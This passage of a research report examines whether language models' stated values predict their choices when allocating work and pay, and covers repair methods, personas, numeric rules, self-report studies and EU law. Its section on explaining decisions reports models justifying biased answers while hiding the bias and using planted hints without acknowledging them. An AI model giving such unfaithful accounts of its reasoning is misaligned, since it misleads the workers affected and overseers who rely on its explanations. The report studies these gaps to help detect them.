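Rakshit and colleagues also built a repair system called VIVALDI. It extracts the values from a draft, compares them with the model's own ratings and lists the discrepancies. A planning model turns the list into instructions, such as adding a concrete reason about reducing risk, and GPT-4o rewrites the draft. One version repairs the reasoning and then generates a new reply. Another repairs a reply written without reasoning, keeping a rewrite only if it matches the ratings at least as well as the previous draft. A combined version repairs the reasoning, then repairs the new reply if it still doesn't match well enough.

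The table shows GPT-4o's results on 500 requests, with up to two rounds of repair. The last column shows how often people preferred the repaired reply to the unrepaired one, excluding ties.

| | Alignment rate | Distance | Preferred by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate reply | 0.451 | 0.168 | – |
| Reply after reasoning | 0.432 | 0.175 | – |
| Repaired reasoning | 0.444 | 0.166 | 60% |
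| Repaired reasoning and reply | 0.521 | 0.145 | 71% |
| Repaired immediate reply | 0.577 | 0.108 | 65% |

Repairing the immediate reply raised the alignment rate by 0.126 and cut the distance by about a third. Repairing only the reasoning raised the rate by 0.012.

The size of these gains is uncertain because the same system labels values during the repair and scores the result. The instructions also tell the rewriting model that the evaluator is strict. The human comparison is more independent, but each percentage rests on at most 60 pairs. The annotators also judged which reply better showed the stated values, and that reply may not give the better advice. Since most of the gap is omissions, part of the gain may come from adding considerations that the first draft reasonably left out.

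The same approach should work better for schedules, because checking them takes only arithmetic. Suppose the manager's stated preference is to give up 20 units of output for equal pay. A program could compare Ana's and Ben's total pay, find the $400 gap and return the schedule for revision. It would catch the conflict whatever the cause. But it would also enforce the stated preference even if the schedule reflected better judgement, so a person should decide which to correct.

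### Personas and assigned values

Another approach is to assign the model a persona or tell it which values to hold. Mahajan and colleagues found that giving models their own ranking of values didn't reliably help, and the evidence for personas is not much better.

When Huang and colleagues had models answer as someone who holds a given value, accuracy fell by up to 10% on questions where the model had already identified the matching action. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because accuracy on those questions starts at 100% and random variation can only lower it.

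Two bachelor's theses from TU Delft tested personas on 616 scenarios, which combine 56 values with 11 topics such as work and inequality. The model rates its agreement with a value, then chooses among six actions, three that favour the value and three that oppose it.

In *Virtue Profiles and Value-Aligned Actions in Language Model Decision-Making*, Schnell (2026) assigned Gemma 4 26B a set of 40 personas, each scored from 1 to 5 on courage, justice, temperance and wisdom. The first two columns of figures below are rough calculations from the published rates.

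| Persona | Agrees with the value | Chooses an action that favours it | Mismatches | Average distance (0 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82% | 71% | 29% | 1.63 |
| Balanced scores | 77% | 71% | 29% | 1.30 |
| Uneven scores | 69% | 70% | 35% | 1.76 |
| Low scores | 11% | 70% | 64% | 2.04 |

Balanced personas reduced the average distance between the model's stated values and its actions by 20.5% but left the share of mismatches unchanged. Schnell concludes that the personas changed how strongly the model's actions expressed its values, but not whether they expressed them. The personas may instead have changed the model's statements. Without a persona, the model strongly agreed with most values, so milder agreement alone could have reduced the distance.

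The low-scoring personas had a much larger effect on statements. The model rejected nearly all the values in its statements but still chose actions that favoured them about as often as before. This fits the idea that statements are easier to change than choices. It might also mean that the favourable actions were often the most sensible ones, whatever the persona.

In *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, Lekkerkerker (2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using 64 personas that covered every combination of high and low concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The average value-action distance shrank with 41 of the personas for Llama 3.2 1B, 39 for Qwen 2.5 3B and only one for Gemma 2 2B.

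A persona's concern for fairness had opposite effects in two of the models. Of the 64 personas, 32 had high concern for fairness and 32 had low concern. For Llama, 15 of the high-concern personas reduced the distance between statements and actions, compared with 26 of the low-concern ones. For Qwen, 24 of the high-concern personas and 15 of the low-concern ones reduced it. A persona that narrows the gap in one model can therefore widen it in another, so it would need testing on each model before use.

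Training on human judgements hasn't solved the problem either. Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B on people's answers to the pirate questions. The models improved mainly by giving the most common human answer, and did not reproduce the range of human opinion. They learned to judge shares, which doesn't show whether they would also divide treasure differently.

### Stating the trade-off as a number

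A model told only to be fair must choose a standard of fairness, decide how much output to give up for it and work out the schedule. A numerical rule settles the first two questions. For example, Ana and Ben's manager could receive this instruction: "Keep total output at 110 units or more, and within that limit make pay as equal as possible." The right answer is two swaps, which produce 112 units and a pay gap of $240, because a third swap would reduce output to 108.

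The rule specifies the standard, so the model can't switch to another meaning of "fair". It also limits in advance how much can be given up to meet that standard, so the model has less reason to make exceptions. Even a model without a stable preference can follow the rule, because the preference comes from the person who wrote it. For the same reason, following the rule makes the gap between the model's own stated preference and its choices matter less, but doesn't close it.

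A minimum output is also clearer than a percentage weight on fairness, since the effect of a weight depends on the units of measurement. A persona score such as "Justice: 4 out of 5" isn't enough, because it doesn't specify how much output a manager should give up. In Schnell's thesis, scores of 5 did no better than scores of 3.

The allocation experiments offer only indirect evidence. In the Social Welfare Function benchmark, presenting fairness as a value in itself barely changed how models shared out the work, so vague appeals seem to have little effect. When the task was to divide goods, Cookson and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini met a fairness condition more reliably when it was stated as pure mathematics, without people or the word "fair". But the models were not told how much efficiency they would lose by meeting that condition. Neither experiment, nor EconEvals, gave the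 model a numerical limit on how much efficiency it could give up for fairness.

A precise rule also doesn't help a model that can't carry it out, and very small models may struggle with numbers. Lekkerkerker described the personas using "high" and "low" because small models handle numerical magnitudes poorly.

One way to avoid this problem is to have an ordinary program calculate the allocation. *Computable Fairness* (2026) describes a formula in which an operator sets a single weight between 0 and 1, with higher values favouring performance over spreading resources widely. The program then finds the allocation that best fits that weight. Fairness in this formula means avoiding concentration, so a manager who wanted equal pay would have to replace that measure with the pay gap.

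To test whether numbers help a language model, a researcher could give the model managing Ana and Ben three versions of the instruction: allocate the work fairly, make pay as equal as possible, and make pay as equal as possible while keeping output at 110 units or more. The researcher could then repeat the last version with minimums of 104 and 116. A model that follows the number should swap four times when the minimum is 104 and once when it is 116.

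## What self-reports of values can be relied on for

A language model's answer about its values can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. For example, an employer choosing a model to assign shifts might ask each candidate whether equal pay matters more than output. The employer might want to use the answer to predict the schedules the model will write, to explain a schedule the model has already written, or to find out which fairness norms it can articulate.

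| Use of the self-report | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting behaviour | The model's answers match the choices it makes in separate conversations |
| Explaining a past decision | The decision would have been different without the reason the model gave |
| Showing which norms a model can articulate | The model defines the norm correctly and recognises cases that meet or break it |

A model's self-report can predict its behaviour even if the report isn't based on self-knowledge. For example, a model's answer that it will equalise pay may come only from reports in its training data of other models doing so. If the model then equalises pay, its answer was still a good prediction.

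A model's explanation of its choice has to be grounded as well as accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two, and counts a self-report as grounded if it depends on the internal state it describes. A model might correctly call itself a transformer (the usual design for language models) because its training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, a model might say it gave Ana the large job because she is faster, when it is only repeating a reason managers often give.

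Of the uses for self-reports, stating a norm requires the least agreement between what a model says and what it does. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose the equal division of goods from a menu but rarely produced one when writing their own. An employer could use models like these to compare standards of fairness and draft a rule, even if the schedules they wrote themselves would not follow it.

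### Models that reported weights they had learned

Some of the best evidence for relying on self-reports comes from preferences that researchers put into models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. He always chose the condo with the higher weighted total.

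The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights behind those choices. Each model made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers estimated the weights it was actually using from these choices. In separate conversations, the model reported how heavily it weighted each attribute. It couldn't see its choices there, so it couldn't infer the weights from them.

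The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights the models used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instilled weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Guesses by the original models, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights the models already had | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights the models already had, after practice in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

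The original models' guesses were almost unrelated to the instilled weights, so common sense can't explain the fine-tuned models' success. Practice on examples of correct reports also helped with characters the examples didn't cover. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

Even so, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. An employer could use the reports to learn roughly which factors most influenced such a model's decisions, but couldn't rely on the exact figures.

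The experiment built on work by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour such as taking risks. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the models could then describe the new tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt pointed to it. Those reports were broad, like "I tend to take risks". "I favour equal pay" is similarly broad, and an employer can't tell from it how much output the model would give up for equal pay.

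Models can also predict some choices that nobody trained them to make. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate conversations, the models chose between two tasks and did the one they picked. The larger the difference in ratings, the more likely they were to pick the higher-rated task. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other, but when it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly.

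Task category explained 68% of the variation in ratings. Coding tasks tended to score high and repetitive ones, such as counting to a billion, scored low. Someone who knew this pattern could have predicted many of the choices without asking the models. The ratings are therefore useful for prediction but weak evidence of self-knowledge.

### Why a leaning on fairness may be harder to report

The models were still playing characters in the last two rows of the table, so those results don't show that models can report their own values. One task was to choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, who didn't appear in the fine-tuning data. The weights reflected the model's prediction of what Valjean would like, and the model could use the same general knowledge to choose the cereal and to report the weights. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test how a model trades off fairness against output when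 it isn't playing a character.

That is probably harder, for several reasons. Fine-tuning a model on choices may also teach it to describe them. Fifty examples of Macbeth choosing low-ceilinged condos could teach it that Macbeth likes low ceilings, and it could use that fact both to make the next choice and to report the preference. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught their models to describe choices in this way, without any "looking inward". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) likewise note that the models may have reported stored knowledge about themselves.

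A model's default leaning on fairness has no such clear source, and the weight it gives to equality may vary between settings. GPT-4o kept pay nearly equal when it assigned jobs in EconEvals but mostly favoured efficiency when it divided goods, so any single figure it gave for that weight would probably have been wrong in one of the two settings.

The reliability of self-reports may also depend on the topic. People have strong opinions about fair pay, unlike Macbeth's ceilings, so a model has learned many popular things to say about it. Those statements may have little to do with how the model assigns work.

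Researchers could test these explanations by fine-tuning a model on the schedules of fictional managers who put random weights on output, the pay gap and the lowest wage. They would ask the fine-tuned model for those weights, then ask the original model for the weights behind its own schedules. If the fine-tuned model's answers were much more accurate, the topic couldn't explain the difference, because both sets of weights would concern the same three quantities.

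### When self-reports fail to predict behaviour

Broad personality questionnaires have been poor predictors of models' behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* compared 12 models' self-reported traits with their behaviour in tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and only 52% of those went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

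Whether a model's traits and behaviour are related as they are in people is a debatable test of its self-reports, because a trait that reliably went with the opposite behaviour would still help predict behaviour. Even in people, broad traits only weakly predict specific behaviour, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the specific task they were about to do, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The models did each task either in the same conversation as the questions or in a separate one.

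| Behaviour | Correlation with self-report, same conversation | Separate conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging its own confidence consistently | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within the same conversation, models' answers to specific questions predicted the first three behaviours about as well as people's intentions predict their own behaviour. The negative figures in the last row mean that models tended to give more stereotyped answers when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

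Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Models' statements about going along with users were fairly stable between the two set-ups, but their behaviour was not, apparently because answering the questions had changed it.

If an employer asks a model about fairness and then has it write a schedule in the same chat, the model's answer could affect the schedule. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend collecting self-reports and behaviour in separate sessions.

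The correlations compare each model with itself under about 54 combinations of settings and prompts. If a model endorsed equal pay and swapped the jobs five times under every combination, its self-report would be perfectly reliable, but the correlation would be undefined because nothing varied. An employer choosing between models instead needs to know whether the model that most strongly endorses equal pay also allocates work most equally.

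Contreras (2026) compared models in this way, though not on fairness, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The 25 models rated themselves on behaviours typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. People then rated the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. For caution it was −0.14, even though the human ratings of caution were the most reliable.

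The models described themselves very consistently over 30 repetitions, so getting the same answer in every interview doesn't show that it is true. Using a second language model to check the answer could make the problem worse. For one of the five traits, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Ana and Ben's employer can avoid the problem by adding up what each worker earns.

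There is a similar mismatch between how models describe their advice and the advice they give. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 25 models rate general statements about the advice they give, then advise users in specific situations. All the models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The comparison covered only situations that divided human opinion, so the impulsive option wasn't obviously the right one.

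Ratings and choices are on different scales, so this isn't necessarily a contradiction. More tellingly, the models' ratings often failed to predict which of them would give more impulsive advice, which fits the weak correlations between stated values and choices in the questionnaire studies. But neither Contreras nor Taubenfeld and colleagues had models allocate work, and the answer to a precise question about pay might predict a schedule better than a general rating predicts advice.

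### Explaining a decision already made

If a worker asks a model why he keeps getting the small jobs, the model will probably give a plausible reason, but it may not be the real one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, describes experiments in which something in the prompt biased a model's answer. When asked to explain, the models usually justified the answer without mentioning the bias. When researchers planted hints, the models used them but acknowledged this in only a minority of their written reasoning. Psychologists showed in the 1970s that people also give confident reasons that had no influence on their choices.

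Models could explain their behaviour better if they had privileged access, meaning information about their own states that an outside observer lacks. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this. A model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But the first model may only have worked out what it would answer, which wouldn't tell it why it would answer that way.

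Some accurate self-reports don't require a model to have special access to its own internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Another model could infer the temperature just as well from the same prompt and sentence. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that accurate answers alone often can't establish introspection, so researchers also need evidence from inside the model.

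One way to test whether a model has access to its own states is to tamper with its internal activity, by adding a pattern that represents some concept, and ask whether it detects anything. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported the tampering and rarely reported it when there was none. Singh and colleagues then added a condition in which they made only the prompt strange, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a particular concept. Both models often reported internal tampering there too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options, they couldn't reliably tell the two conditions apart. They may have detected that something was unusual without any access to their own states.

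*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable, and interprets its results as showing that models process information about their internal state before they report it. But detecting an artificial disturbance is much simpler than identifying which of several facts about Ben led to his assignment.

The employer can test the model's explanation without settling this debate by changing only the fact it mentions and rerunning the assignment several times. If the model's explanation is that Ben got the small job because he finished late yesterday, but he gets it just as often when the record shows he was on time, his lateness probably didn't decide the assignment, although it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. The explanation is useful here mainly because it suggests which fact to change.

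### Interviewing a model and trying it out

An interview with the model can show whether it understands the employer's standard, but not whether it will follow that standard. The employer could describe the schedule with no swaps and the one with five, and ask which gives equal pay and which gives the most output. The employer could also ask what else the model would need to know. If the answer leaves out whether Ben can refuse a shift, or whether the workers have agreed to a rota, the model may need more detailed instructions.

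To find out how candidate models would allocate its work, the employer needs to test them on its own schedules. It could have each model write new schedules for a set of past weeks, without seeing the ones a human manager wrote. The trial should use the same prompt, model version and information as the real job, and no interview questions. If the employer uses the earlier rule with a minimum output of 110 units, any ten-day schedule without exactly two swaps is an error.

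The past weeks should include awkward ones, with a worker off sick or three jobs for two people. The employer should also rerun each week with the workers' names swapped and the list reversed, to check for bias.

A short trial can easily miss occasional failures. If errors in different weeks are independent, a model that breaks the rule in 5% of weeks has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 weeks without an error (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Running the same easy week 59 times would be much less informative than running 59 different ones.

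Even a thorough trial on past records can't test how people respond to the schedules, such as whether Ben would quit after a month of small jobs. It also can't test what happens when the model's decisions limit what it learns. If the model rarely gives Ben a large job, it gets little evidence of whether he has become faster, so an accurate judgement of him in March could be out of date by September.

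After the model starts work, the employer should track the total each worker has earned, as well as the pay gap in each schedule. A gap of $20 a week adds up to $1,040 in a year if it always favours Ana. The employer should also give Ben an occasional large job to check his speed. It should repeat the trial whenever it edits the prompt or the provider updates the model, because a new version may assign the work differently even if its stated values are the same.

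### Evidence from real workplaces

None of the allocation experiments described so far involved a language model assigning paid work in a real organisation. The workers were imaginary or were themselves language models. The experiments can identify gaps that an employer should look for, but they can't establish how common those gaps are in workplaces or how much pay people lose because of them.

Delivery and taxi apps have allocated work by algorithm for years. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people in the industry. The workers neither understood nor trusted how apps distributed orders, and believed human teams ultimately controlled the rules. They wanted a person to handle complaints about penalties and pay.

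The study covers platform algorithms in general and doesn't test language models, so it isn't evidence about how a language model would divide work or whether its schedules would match its stated values. It does give an employer practical grounds to let Ben take a complaint to a person, because a chatbot's fluent explanation might satisfy him without giving the real reason for its decision.

### The legal position in the European Union

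The EU AI Act classifies some uses of AI at work as high-risk, meaning they are legal but carry extra duties. These include systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or on personal traits or characteristics. A model that gives someone a larger job because they have worked faster would probably fall into this category, while one that alternates jobs by date, regardless of who the workers are, probably wouldn't. The classification depends on the intended use, so a model's self-reports about fairness don't affect it.

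The Act exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a model that estimates each worker's performance from personal records would probably count as profiling them.

Employers who use a high-risk system must inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it operates and keep its logs. An employer who turns a general-purpose chatbot into a system for assigning shifts may also legally become its provider, which brings further duties such as risk management and technical documentation.

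These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as task allocation, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. The employer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Passing on the model's own account of why Ben earned less would be risky, since that account may leave out what determined his pay. If the employer has logs of the information the model received, it can rerun the assignment to check the account.
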